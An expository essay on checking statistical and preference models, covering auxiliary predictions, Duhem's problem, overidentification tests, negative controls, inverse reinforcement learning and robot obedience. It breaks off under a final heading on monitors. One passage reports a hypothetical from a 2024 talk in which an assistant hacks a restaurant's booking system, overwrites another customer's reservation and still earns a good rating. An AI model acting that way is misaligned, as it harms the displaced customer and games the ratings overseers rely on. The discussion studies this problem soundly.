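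A rule without this bias can still give wrong answers if it misses a relevant feature of the data. Suppose the data follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, whose 99th percentile is 4.6. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a 99th percentile of 3.3. As the data accumulate, the intervals from a normal prediction rule narrow around 3.3 and almost never contain the true value. Frazier and Wang propose a posterior predictive check to test whether a prediction rule gives reliable inferences, and demonstrate it on two simulated examples and a real regression data set.

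## Predicting phenomena the model was not fitted to

Posterior predictive checks on the clinic's daily totals can't separate the two explanations of its missed appointments if both imply the same distribution of totals. But the explanations make different predictions about how often people who miss appointments on the same day belong to the same family, and neither was fitted to that information.

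### From a latent variable to a new observable

Suppose an analyst fits a model to data x through a latent variable z and parameters θ. If the model also describes how z affects another observable, w, it implies a distribution for w:

p(w | x) = ∫ p(w | z, θ) p(z, θ | x) dz dθ

The factor p(z, θ | x) is the posterior from the fit, and p(w | z, θ) links the latent variable to the new observable. The formula assumes that x provides no further information about w once z and θ are known. To simulate the prediction, the analyst draws z and θ from the posterior, draws w given those values, and repeats this many times. The analyst then checks where the observed w falls among the simulated values.

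A prediction is auxiliary if the data used to test it played no part in the fit, and either differ in kind from the fitted data or come from conditions the fitted data do not cover. For example, if a model is fitted to how commuters travel today, its prediction of their choices after a new railway opens is auxiliary. Its prediction of a random tenth of today's journeys, held out from the fit, is still primary, and two models that agree about today's journeys will pass or fail that test together.

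If the analyst instead uses w as an extra training objective, fitting the model to x and w at the same time, the fit adjusts z and θ to match both. This may well improve the estimates, but a match with w is then no more surprising than the clinic's match on the mean.

### A shop with falling sales

An online shop sold an average of 100 items a day in May but 80 a day in June. In one model, each visit leads to a sale with a fixed probability of 10%, so visits must have fallen from 1,000 a day to 800. In a second model, visits stayed at 1,000 a day, so the purchase rate must have fallen from 10% to 8%. The owner should advertise if the first model is right, and look for a fault in the shop if the second is.

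Both models fit the average exactly. They also give daily sales almost the same standard deviation, 8.5 in the first and 8.6 in the second, so years of further sales data would hardly help to tell them apart.

We can choose between the two models by checking the server's visit log. Given the 2,400 sales in June's 30 days, the first model predicts an average of 800 logged visits a day, with a standard deviation of about 15, and the second predicts 1,000. If the logged average is 1,000, the first model's prediction is off by about 13 standard deviations.

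This works because each model predicts a particular number of visits. A third model might leave both visits and purchase rate unknown. Sales then determine only their product, so 800 visits at 10%, 1,000 at 8% and 1,600 at 5% all fit, and the prediction for the log depends mainly on the prior. The log would help to estimate the purchase rate, but it could hardly show that the model is wrong. To test the model, the owner would need another observable. For example, if she blames a new payment page for the lower purchase rate, she should find more abandoned baskets at that page.

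### What the argument assumes

An auxiliary prediction counts for or against a model's account of z on three premises:

1. The latent variable drives both x and w.
2. The model describes the link from z to w correctly.
3. The analyst did not use w to fit or choose the model.

The first premise is too weak. Suppose the owner tests the shop's first model by predicting how many parcels the courier collects. Visits affect parcels only through sales, so both models predict 80 a day, and a match is no evidence about visits. The test is useful only if w depends on some part of z that x does not determine. Mayo's severity standard also requires this, since the model should probably have failed the test if its account of z were wrong.

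The third premise is easy to break without noticing. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, point out that economists often choose a model's final form after seeing how earlier forms fitted the data, which reduces the value of any later test on those data. The same applies to w. If the owner tries ten models and keeps the one that matches the visit log, the log has become part of the fit, even if no formula includes it.

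The second premise causes the most trouble. Suppose customer visits fell to 800 a day, but in June automated programs began to visit the site 200 times a day. The log would still show 1,000, and the owner would reject the right model because log entries no longer matched customer visits.

### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in the early twentieth century. Gillies (1995) states it in logical terms in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*. A theory T yields an observable prediction O only together with auxiliary assumptions A, such as those about how the instruments work. If O is false, T and A can't both be true, but logic alone does not determine which to give up.

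In the nineteenth century, Uranus did not follow the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Adams and Leverrier blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets and worked out where an eighth would have to be. In 1846 observers found Neptune less than one degree from the predicted position. Mercury's orbit also turned about 41 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicted. Leverrier again proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. This time Newton's theory was wrong. Einstein's general relativity predicts an extra 42.89 seconds per century, which is within the measurement's margin of error.

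Duhem thought that scientists have to settle such cases by good sense. Gillies cites Duhem's example of Biot, who defended the particle theory of light by adding one assumption after another. Although logic did not force him to, Biot gave up the theory when Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* expresses doubt that good sense helps much, since the two planetary anomalies looked alike but needed opposite responses.

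Analysts can often do better than relying on good sense by testing the link separately. Suppose the shop's owner is 90% sure of a model and 60% sure that the log is accurate, that the two are independent, and that the prediction succeeds if both are right and fails otherwise. The probability of failure is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. If the prediction fails, the probability that the model is wrong is 0.1/0.46, or 22%, and the probability that the log is wrong is 0.4/0.46, or 87%. (These add up to more than 100% because both may be wrong.) If she first audits the log and becomes 99% sure of it, the same failure makes it 92% probable that the model is wrong.

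It also helps to test several predictions that rely on different assumptions to connect the model to the data. If the visit log, the advertising network's click count and the number of new accounts all contradict the model, the owner can keep it only by supposing three separate faults.

### Tests of overidentifying restrictions

Econometricians have a formal test for whether several ways of estimating the same quantity agree. Suppose an economist wants to know how far sales of fish fall when the price rises. Comparing prices with sales won't answer this, because a surge in demand raises both. She needs an instrument, a variable that affects the price but has no other connection with demand. Storms at sea might work, because they reduce the catch, and so might the cost of diesel for the boats.

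If storms raise the price by 10% and sales fall by 8%, each 1% rise in price reduces sales by 0.8%. If more expensive diesel raises the price by 5% and sales fall by 2%, each 1% rise reduces sales by 0.4%. These are two estimates of one unknown, so the model is overidentified. If the model were fitted to the storms alone, it would predict a 4% fall in sales when diesel becomes more expensive, twice the actual fall.

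The usual test statistic, Hansen's J, covers any number of instruments. Each instrument gives a condition that should hold on average if the model is right, namely that the instrument is uncorrelated with the model's errors. J is

J = n ḡ′ W ḡ

where n is the number of observations, ḡ lists the average violations of the conditions at the best-fitting parameters, and W gives more weight to violations that the data measure precisely. With m conditions and k parameters, J approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − k degrees of freedom if all the conditions hold. For two independent estimates of one number, it reduces to the squared difference divided by the sum of their variances. If both fish estimates have a standard error of 0.1, J = 0.4²/(0.1² + 0.1²) = 8, and the p-value is 0.005.

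A rejection brings back Duhem's problem, because it doesn't show which assumption is false. Storms would be a bad instrument if they also keep shoppers at home. But both instruments could be good, and the mistake could be assuming that buyers respond the same way to a price rise that lasts a week as to one that lasts a year.

Passing can be even weaker evidence. Suppose the economist uses wave height and wind speed as her two instruments, a 1% price rise really cuts sales by 0.5%, and a storm that raises the price by 10% also keeps 3% of shoppers at home. Sales fall by 8%, and both instruments give the same wrong estimate of 0.8%. Collecting more data would not make them disagree. *A note on the (in)consistency of the test of overidentifying restrictions* (2012) works out which errors the test misses in this way. Parente and Santos Silva (2012), in *A cautionary note on tests of overidentifying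 restrictions*, conclude that these tests give little information about whether the conditions implied by the economic model are valid. The tests check whether the instruments agree, and agreement is much stronger evidence when the instruments would go wrong for different reasons.

### Why a latent variable needs varied predictions

In an essay on misspecification, Steinhardt applies the same idea to latent variables. Economists infer buyers' utilities from purchases, and machine-learning researchers hope to infer what people value from their behavior. But any model that uses utilities to predict purchases has a "reduced form", a formula that predicts purchases just as well directly from circumstances, without utilities. Steinhardt therefore argues that predicting purchases well doesn't show that the variable labeled "the utility function" captures buyers' actual utilities.

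His example is a model of drink purchases that has no data on the weather, although people want cold drinks on warm days. He says that leaving out temperature can shift its effect onto another variable that goes with warm weather, make the utility estimates less certain, or bring them closer together so that chance can explain the varying choices.

Suppose, for example, that half the days are warm, and customers choose a cold drink 90% of the time on warm days and 10% of the time on cool ones. In a standard choice model, the difference in utility between two options is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. Because half the drinks are cold overall, the model's estimate of this difference is zero, which implies that customers are indifferent. The true value is 2.2 on warm days and −2.2 on cool days.

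Now suppose the café discounts cold drinks on 80% of warm days and 20% of cool days, and that the discount has no effect. Customers will choose cold drinks 74% of the time on discount days and 26% of the time on other days. In a model that includes the discount, the discount will appear to nearly triple demand for cold drinks, and held-out days from the same year will show the same pattern. If the café then offers the discount every day, the model will predict that 74% of customers choose cold drinks, but the actual share will stay at 50%.

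Steinhardt proposes a stricter standard of success, by which a value for a parameter or latent variable is good if it leads to accurate predictions in a wide variety of situations, including ones created by intervention. Any aspect of the latent variable that would show up in one of those situations then has to be right, though the variable may not match reality in other respects. His example is timber auctions, where predicting bids under new rules requires knowing what the timber is worth to each bidder.

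He admits that it is unclear how to train a model to this standard, since there are no data on situations that never happened. One commenter on the essay objected that counterfactual reasoning doesn't get around misspecification, because predicting a counterfactual also requires a well-specified model. The objection seems right about training, but the standard can still serve as a test whenever someone creates a new situation, as a railway did in San Francisco and a government did in Mexico.

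### Forecasting a railway before it opened

In the early 1970s, planners mostly forecast traffic with gravity models, which make the flow between two zones proportional to their sizes and inversely proportional to the travel time. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls that such models could say little about a new kind of transport. He proposed to model each traveller's choice instead. In his multinomial logit model, the probability of choosing option i is

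P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

where Vᵢ is the average utility of the option, which depends on features such as its cost and the time spent waiting. Because utility attaches to the features, the model can assign a utility to a train that nobody has ridden yet.

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system, or BART, was then under construction around San Francisco. McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972, carried out a larger survey in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975 when the trains were running. The model's forecasts for journeys to work were:

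| Mode | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Car, alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |

The official forecast had been about 15% of work trips. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that BART initially forecast 258,500 passengers for 1975, but 131,400 rode. BART was not an unusually bad case. Voulgaris (2019) reports that in 1989 Don Pickrell examined all ten federally funded American rail projects then in operation and found that forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65%.

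So McFadden's model passed a test that most forecasts of the kind failed, but this does not show that it had the right account of travellers' preferences. McFadden says his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and predicted too many bus passengers. The predicted BART share was off by 0.1 percentage points, but the predicted share for driving alone was off by 4.1.

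The form of the model may explain part of the error for buses. In a simple logit model, a new option takes the same proportion of travellers from every existing one. A train is a closer substitute for a bus than for a car, so one would expect it to take a larger proportion of bus passengers than of car travellers. Anyone who had checked only the BART forecast would have missed the error for buses, which is a good reason to check all of a model's predictions about a new situation, not only the most important one.

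### A school subsidy in Mexico

Todd and Wolpin describe two earlier tests of this general kind in economics. In 1997, Keane and Wolpin fitted a model of careers to men aged 16 to 26 and used it to forecast their jobs at later ages. Careers follow strong age trends, so models with quite different accounts of how people decide might have forecast almost equally well. In 1992, Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise set a harder test by fitting models to retirements at one firm before 1982, then forecasting how workers would respond when the firm offered a bonus for retiring.

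Todd and Wolpin went further and forecast the effect of a new programme. In 1997, Mexico began PROGRESA, which paid poor families if their children attended school regularly. The payments averaged 55 dollars a month, about a quarter of family income. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly assigned 506 villages to join it or wait. Families in the 320 treatment villages began receiving payments in autumn 1998.

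In the model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and which of their children should study, work or stay at home, taking future years into account. Todd and Wolpin fitted it to families in the control villages, and to families in the treatment villages before the payments began. None of these families had received a subsidy, and the direct cost of school did not vary. But a child of 12 to 15 at school gives up a wage, and wages did vary. Todd and Wolpin used this variation to estimate how families respond to changes in the cost of school, then treated the subsidy as extra income that a family receives only if the child attends.

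The link from wages to subsidies depends on parents treating a peso of subsidy like a peso of a child's earnings. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago's model of the same programme lets the two differ, but fitting it required data from after the payments began. Todd and Wolpin also assume that control families did not expect to join later. They could partly test this, because such expectations should have made the model fit worse in 1998 than in 1997. It fitted about equally well in both years.

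The model predicted that about 75% of girls and 77% of boys aged 12 to 15 in the treatment villages would attend school under the programme, and both predictions were within one percentage point of the actual rates. The size of the subsidy's effect is a stricter test, since most of these children would have gone to school anyway. For girls, the model predicted a rise of 10.1 points, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3, depending on the comparison method. For boys, the model predicted an effect of similar size, but the experimental estimates were smaller and mostly not statistically distinguishable from zero.

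The model overestimated the subsidy's effect on boys' attendance but still predicted their attendance accurately, because its predictions for 12- to 15-year-olds without a subsidy tended to be a few points too low and the two errors partly cancelled. The forecasts were also 7 to 8 points too high for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age, although the experiment measured the effect on this small group imprecisely.

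Todd and Wolpin then used the model to compare untried policies. It predicts that spending the same money only on sixth grade and above would increase the gain in years of schooling by about a quarter. It also predicts that a bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade would cost more than the original subsidy and add less schooling on average. The experiment supports the first prediction better than the second. Moving the payments to later grades depends on the same response to yearly payments that the experiment tested. The bonus would work only if parents plan several years ahead, which a single year of attendance data can't show.

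### Predicting no effect

Some of the most useful auxiliary predictions are predictions of no effect. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, recommend them to epidemiologists for detecting bias in observational studies. A negative control outcome is one that the treatment can't affect but that the suspected bias would. If treated and untreated people differ on it, something other than the treatment must explain the difference.

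Influenza vaccination is a well-known case. Many observational studies had found that older people who received the vaccine were much less likely to die during the influenza season. If the vaccine explained this, the difference should disappear when there is no influenza to protect against. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) tested that prediction on 72,527 people aged 65 and over, followed for eight years. The relative risk is the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people:

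| Period | Relative risk of death | Relative risk of hospitalisation for pneumonia or influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Before the influenza season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During the season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After the season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Vaccinated people had the greatest advantage before the season, when the vaccine could not have helped them, probably because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. When the researchers adjusted for illnesses recorded in medical files, the apparent benefit grew in all three periods, so the usual correction made the problem worse.

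The check shows a bias, but it doesn't give the vaccine's true effect. Dividing the in-season relative risk by the pre-season one would give 0.56/0.39, or about 1.4, which would imply that vaccination raised the risk of death by 40%. The bias evidently fades over time, perhaps because some of the healthy people who were vaccinated in autumn have become ill by spring. If it faded steadily, the relative risk in mid-season would be about 0.57 with a useless vaccine, almost exactly what the study found. The result is therefore consistent with either no effect on deaths or a modest one. CIDRAP's *Fresh doubts, new support for flu shots for seniors* cites a randomised Dutch trial in which vaccination reduced confirmed influenza by 50% among all volunteers, but by only 23% among those over 70.

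A revised model can pass the check. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported on a 2008 study led by Michael Jackson in which vaccinated people at first appeared to have a 40% lower risk of pneumonia before flu season. This advantage practically vanished after the researchers accounted for frailty and illness. That is fair evidence for the revision, provided that they did not choose the measures of frailty to make the advantage vanish. If they did, the pre-season data became part of the fit, and they would need another control to test the result.

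*Spotlight influenza*, a Finnish study of eight influenza seasons, used off-season hospital admissions for respiratory infections as its control. If the 95% interval for the adjusted relative risk included 1, the researchers judged that remaining bias was unlikely. This rule is risky with small samples, because an interval from 0.6 to 1.1 includes 1 but is also compatible with a 40% bias. A safer test would be whether the interval excludes every bias large enough to change the conclusion.

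The control must also be open to the same bias as the main outcome. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* discusses biases that arise when some patients see doctors more often and so have more of their illnesses recorded. For a study of major strokes, it suggests major fractures as a control, since both send people straight to hospital. Fractures would be a poor control for a study of mild infections, because people who rarely see a doctor still go to hospital with a broken hip. The control would show no difference even if half their infections had gone unrecorded.

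## Models of human preferences and the limits of behavioural checks

Researchers cannot observe how much a person values something, so they have to infer preferences from behaviour. A model can predict that behaviour well and still get the preferences wrong.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

In machine learning, this inference is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The inverse problem starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function. If a person takes actions a₁, …, aₙ in situations s₁, …, sₙ, the posterior for her reward function R is

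p(R | actions) ∝ p(R) P(a₁ | s₁, R) ⋯ P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

To calculate the likelihood, the analyst needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how someone with a given reward function acts. A common choice is the softmax model:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a in situation s and chooses well from then on. The sum covers every action open to her. The formula has the same form as McFadden's logit model. The parameter β sets how reliably she picks the best action, and at β = 0 she chooses at random. If one drink is worth 1 more to her than the other, she chooses it 73% of the time when β = 1 and 95% of the time when β = 3.

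In a follow-up to Steinhardt's essay on latent variables, Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways the behavioural model can be wrong. Suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed because she wants a drink. If the model assumes she knew the opening hours, the analyst will wrongly infer that she wanted a walk.

### A task finished on the last day

In their most detailed example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1, or waits. She gets a reward r for finishing, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. Alice waits eight days and works on the ninth, and the analyst tries to infer r.

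The first model assumes that Alice is optimal apart from softmax noise. If the task were worth doing, an optimal person would do it on the first day, because waiting gains her nothing. Each day of waiting is therefore evidence that r is less than 1. After six days, the posterior assigns very high probability to Alice not caring about the task.

The second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people divide the size of a benefit or burden d days away by 1 + kd. If k = 1, a day's work seems half as burdensome to Alice if she leaves it until tomorrow. She can care about the task and still put it off every day until the deadline. Under this model, the posterior probability that she doesn't care never becomes high.

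When Alice finally works, the first model's estimate of r returns almost to its prior mean. Steinhardt and Evans explain that the model now attributes the whole sequence to high noise.

A check on each day's prediction would have found nothing wrong for eight days, because the first model predicted that Alice would wait. The model could first fail the check on day nine, and even then the evidence is modest. If we ignore the delay penalty, someone for whom the task is not worth doing has the same probability of working every day, and that probability is below one half. With a flat prior on it, the chance that she works on day nine after waiting for eight days is about 10%.

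A better test quantity is the number of tasks that Alice finishes on the last possible day. No combination of reward and noise in the first model gives a last-day finish a probability above about 4%. If she also leaves a second task until its last day, the probability of both finishes under this model is at most 0.2%, so the model clearly fails.

An auxiliary prediction could expose the fault much sooner. Suppose someone tells Alice on day seven that the deadline has been moved to that night. The first model predicts that she will probably let it pass, while the second predicts a good chance that she will do the work.

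### Robots that estimate how well their model fits

The first model of Alice ended up blaming noise, and a high noise estimate can itself be a warning that a model is wrong. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used this idea to keep a small quadcopter away from a person walking through the same room. Their model assumes that the person is heading directly for a known goal. They treat β as a measure of confidence in the model, whatever the person's actual rationality, and update its distribution b(β) after each movement:

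new b(β) ∝ P(action | situation, β) × old b(β)

Suppose the person can step towards the goal or sideways, and a step towards the goal is worth 1 more. The probability of a sideways step is about 1 in 22,000 if β = 10, but 49% if β = 0.05. One sideways step therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower value by about 10,700, which outweighs the evidence from 13 steps towards the goal. When β is low, the forecast spreads over much of the room and the robot gives the person more space. The method also gradually discounts old observations, so confidence can recover.

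Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, so the people could not react to the robot. They compared a version of the robot that inferred β with versions that fixed it at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the model left out, the robot that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner, while the other two came closer to the person. When people walked to an unknown goal, all three kept similar distances, but the robot that inferred β was several seconds faster.

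A low β works as a "none of the above" option that still gives definite probabilities, because when β is near zero the model treats all actions as about equally likely. But a person walking round a spill isn't moving at random, so a low β shows that the model is failing without showing what she will do next.

*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) extended the method to several robots and several people. According to Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, the robots in earlier demonstrations had to move slowly, with no more than two people around them. Their own version simulates 8,192 possible paths at once on a graphics processor and can update the forecast for one person about 125 times a second. They tested it on a real wheeled robot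 in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people.

At first the robot was too cautious around several people, because the forecasts covered most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone who was standing still, which frees up space but could make the robot slow to respond when someone suddenly sets off. There were still some near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. The experiment shows that the method is fast enough for a small crowd, but not how much safer it makes the robot, because they did not run the same trials with a fixed β.

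### Mistaking one preference for another

A robot can also use β when learning how a person wants a task done. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model contained three features that people might care about, including the distances from the cup to the table and to the laptop. The robot inferred the weights on these features together with β.

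When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, a preference the model left out, β was low whatever the weights. But when the person started in a different position, some of the paths that avoided the body also avoided the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

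This is the weakness of using β as a warning, because β is low only when no setting of the model explains the behaviour. Other demonstrations with the person in that position ignored the laptop and gave a low β, so varied demonstrations helped. Bobu and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models become more flexible, because a flexible model can explain almost any single demonstration.

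The warning can also be false. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, while the model's optimal path dropped it straight down. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy even though the model contained the right feature. Using all 12 demonstrations together gave the right answer.

In another experiment, people pushed the arm while it was moving. The robot estimated β from each push by comparing it with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on a known feature:

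β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent one, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight on effort. A wasteful push gives a low β, which suggests that the person wanted to change something else, so the robot learns less from the push.

Twelve new participants compared this robot with one that learned equally from every push. When they corrected something outside the model, such as the angle of the cup, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the behaviour they had been told to teach. When they corrected something inside the model, the two robots did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the robot that estimated β, but they didn't rate it as significantly better at completing the task. Ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing,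 but it doesn't add the missing feature to the model.

### When a robot should obey

A robot that doubts its model could simply follow orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes, in *Should Robots be Obedient?* They prove that a robot with the right model can do better than one that always obeys, because it can infer what the person wants and disregard some of her mistaken orders. In their simulations, though, a robot whose model lacked some of the features she cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

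To detect missing features, the robot tests a prediction that the right model should almost always get right. If the robot estimates the person's preferences by maximum likelihood from a single order, the action that looks best should be the one she ordered, because some set of preferences will usually make that order the best choice. The robot obeys its first ten orders and tests this prediction on each one separately. If the prediction fails too often, the robot keeps obeying, and otherwise it starts to use its own judgement.

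Suppose there are ten possible actions but the robot's model has only one feature, such as speed. Only the fastest or the slowest action can be best, so if a person orders any of the other eight, the order contradicts the model. With ten features, almost any of the ten actions is best for some set of preferences, so almost no order can contradict the model. Checking orders against the model can therefore detect a model that is too simple, but it has almost no chance of finding a fault in a very flexible one.

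In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were missing. Milli and colleagues also found that extra features did much less harm than missing ones, which is a reason to prefer the more complex model when in doubt.

### Small errors in prediction, large errors in reward

A robot that checks its model of human preferences against behaviour can detect an error only when the model explains some of that behaviour badly, and a wrong model may explain nearly all of it. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on dull work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys dull work predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but if small errors elsewhere make it wrong on two of the first 99 days, its accuracy is 98%, lower than the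 wrong model's.

They suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and focusing on getting those right. If day 100 counts as much as the other 99 days combined, the first model scores 50% and the second 99%. But an analyst has to suspect that there is a goal before she can decide which day matters. Offering the person a shortcut to the goal would be a stronger test, since the first model predicts that the person will carry on with the dull work.

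Steinhardt and Evans doubt that a model that captures a person's goal will reliably predict her behaviour best, though one might expect it to predict the details of how she works as well. They point out that linguists describe sentences as trees, yet the language models that best predicted the next word at the time treated text essentially as a chain.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how far the inferred rewards can be from the true ones when the behavioural model is wrong. Let f be the behavioural model that the analyst assumes and g the one that the person really follows. The analyst observes the behaviour g(R*), where R* is the true reward function, and infers a reward function R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R*). The model f is ε-robust to g if four conditions hold:

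1. R̂ is always within a distance ε of R*.
2. When f is the right model, the inferred rewards are also within ε of the true ones.
3. f can produce any behaviour that g can.
4. f and g are different.

The third condition means the wrong model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly. A posterior predictive check on that behaviour would then show no misfit, however far R̂ is from R*.

The choice of distance between reward functions also matters. Doubling every reward can move the function a long way in ordinary numerical distance without changing how a person ranks her options. If the rewards are tiny, replacing them with their negatives moves the function very little but reverses the ranking. Skalse and Abate therefore use distance measures designed for comparing reward functions.

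They give necessary and sufficient conditions for robustness and conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. One misspecification they analyse is a wrong discount rate. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a reward of 1 today and a prize in 100 days. If she discounts the future by 1% a day, the prize is worth 2.7 to her. An analyst who assumes 5% a day will infer that it is worth 169, and that account also fits her indifference exactly.

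A choice with a different delay can tell the two apart. If the prize is only 50 days away and β = 1, she will choose it about 66% of the time, but the analyst's model predicts that she will almost always choose it.

They also study small changes in the observed behaviour. Under the softmax model with β = 1, if someone takes the worse of two actions once in a thousand times, the inferred difference in value is 6.9. If she takes it once in a million times, the difference is 13.8. The rate at which she takes the worse action changes by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the inferred difference doubles.

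Some errors do little damage. Milli and colleagues prove that if only the noise level is wrong, maximum-likelihood estimation scales all the rewards by the same factor, so the robot's choices stay the same. Skalse and Abate's conclusion also concerns the worst case, and the error in a particular application may be much smaller. But an analyst who relies on the error being small needs some evidence about how people's behaviour departs from the model, which a good fit alone doesn't provide.

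### When the wrong values predict everything

Testing a model in new situations exposes the wrong discount rate and the model of dull work, but it does not always help. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the risks, or he may believe that he would start again whatever happened. One theory is that Bob values smoking, and the other is that he doesn't but smokes because he is addicted. If both theories predict that he will smoke in every situation, we cannot tell from his smoking which is right.

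More data would not help, because the posterior odds stay equal to the prior odds if both theories give Bob's behaviour the same probability. The theory that Bob values smoking even meets Steinhardt's stricter standard, since it predicts accurately in a wide range of situations. For this reason, Steinhardt and Evans consider the problem more profound than the earlier cases of misspecification. In practice, an assistant that accepted this theory might offer Bob cigarettes.

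A real smoker would usually provide other evidence. He might say that he wants to stop, or pay for a course that he never finishes. But an analyst needs a further assumption to treat this as evidence about his values, since he might say he wants to stop just to please his family.

Steinhardt and Evans discuss one such assumption, that people's choices reflect their values better when they put more time and effort into choosing. An analyst should therefore try to predict what Bob would choose after thinking it over, consulting experts and perhaps trying life without cigarettes. The two theories then make different predictions if reflection would change his choice. But the assumption also brings back Duhem's problem in a harder form, because nobody can check reflective choices against a direct record of values, whereas the shop's owner could audit her visit log by counting visits another way.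 If Bob still chose to smoke after a month's reflection, he might value smoking, or he might need more than a month.

The problem also affects AI systems trained on human ratings. In her 2024 talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees the reservation and gives a good rating. A reward model trained on such ratings could predict new ones accurately and still reward the hacking.

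Asking a language model what people want might help, and Dragan considers this promising because current models often get this right. But she gives an example where a model rejected a plan to make people merely think they were happy if it was asked to explain its answer, and accepted the plan if it was asked only for yes or no. A more direct test for the restaurant booking is to tell the user how the assistant got the table and ask for a new rating.

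## Checking a deployed model continuously

A deployed model keeps making predictions, and each outcome arrives some time after its prediction. A hospital may use the same model for years to estimate which patients are at risk of infection. Because the model can begin to fail on any day, checking one finished data set is not enough. The hospital needs a monitor that processes predictions and outcomes as they arrive and can raise an alarm at any point.

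### Forecasts made before the outcome

In 1984, the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging models by the forecasts they make before each outcome. He called this approach prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". According to *Prequential probability* (2009), his prequential principle is that a test of a forecaster should use only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the strategy behind the forecasts. Dawid calls it "a rather vague principle" in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023). Its practical advantage is that an analyst can apply it to a model whose inner workings are secret or too complicated to examine.

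*Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) repeats one of Dawid's examples, a weather forecaster in Chicago who made 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts between 1972 and 1976. To check them, we group the forecasts by their stated probability of rain and count how often it rained in each group. The Chicago frequencies matched the forecasts well. But a forecaster who gave the city's average frequency of rain every day would also pass this test, even though those forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which days were more likely to be rainy.

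A Bayesian model automatically produces a sequence of forecasts. With a flat prior, the café model gives tea a probability of 1/2 on the first day and (teas so far + 1)/(days so far + 2) on each later day. Each order tests a forecast based only on the prior and earlier orders, so the analyst doesn't check a forecast against the data used to make it.

When the forecast is a distribution over numbers, the analyst can convert each outcome to a u-value, as in Covington and Miller's checks. Forecasters call this u-value the probability integral transform, or PIT. Suppose a model's forecast for a shop's sales tomorrow is a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the shop sells 85 items, the PIT is 0.07. Like other u-values, the PITs should be independent and uniform if the model is right.

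The shape of the PIT histogram suggests what is wrong. A U shape means the forecasts are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are consistently too high or too low (Farran, 2026, *When Your Model Stops Working*). For example, if the standard deviation of the shop's sales is really 20, about 41% of the PITs will fall below 0.05 or above 0.95, instead of 10%.

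### Monitors built on forecast errors

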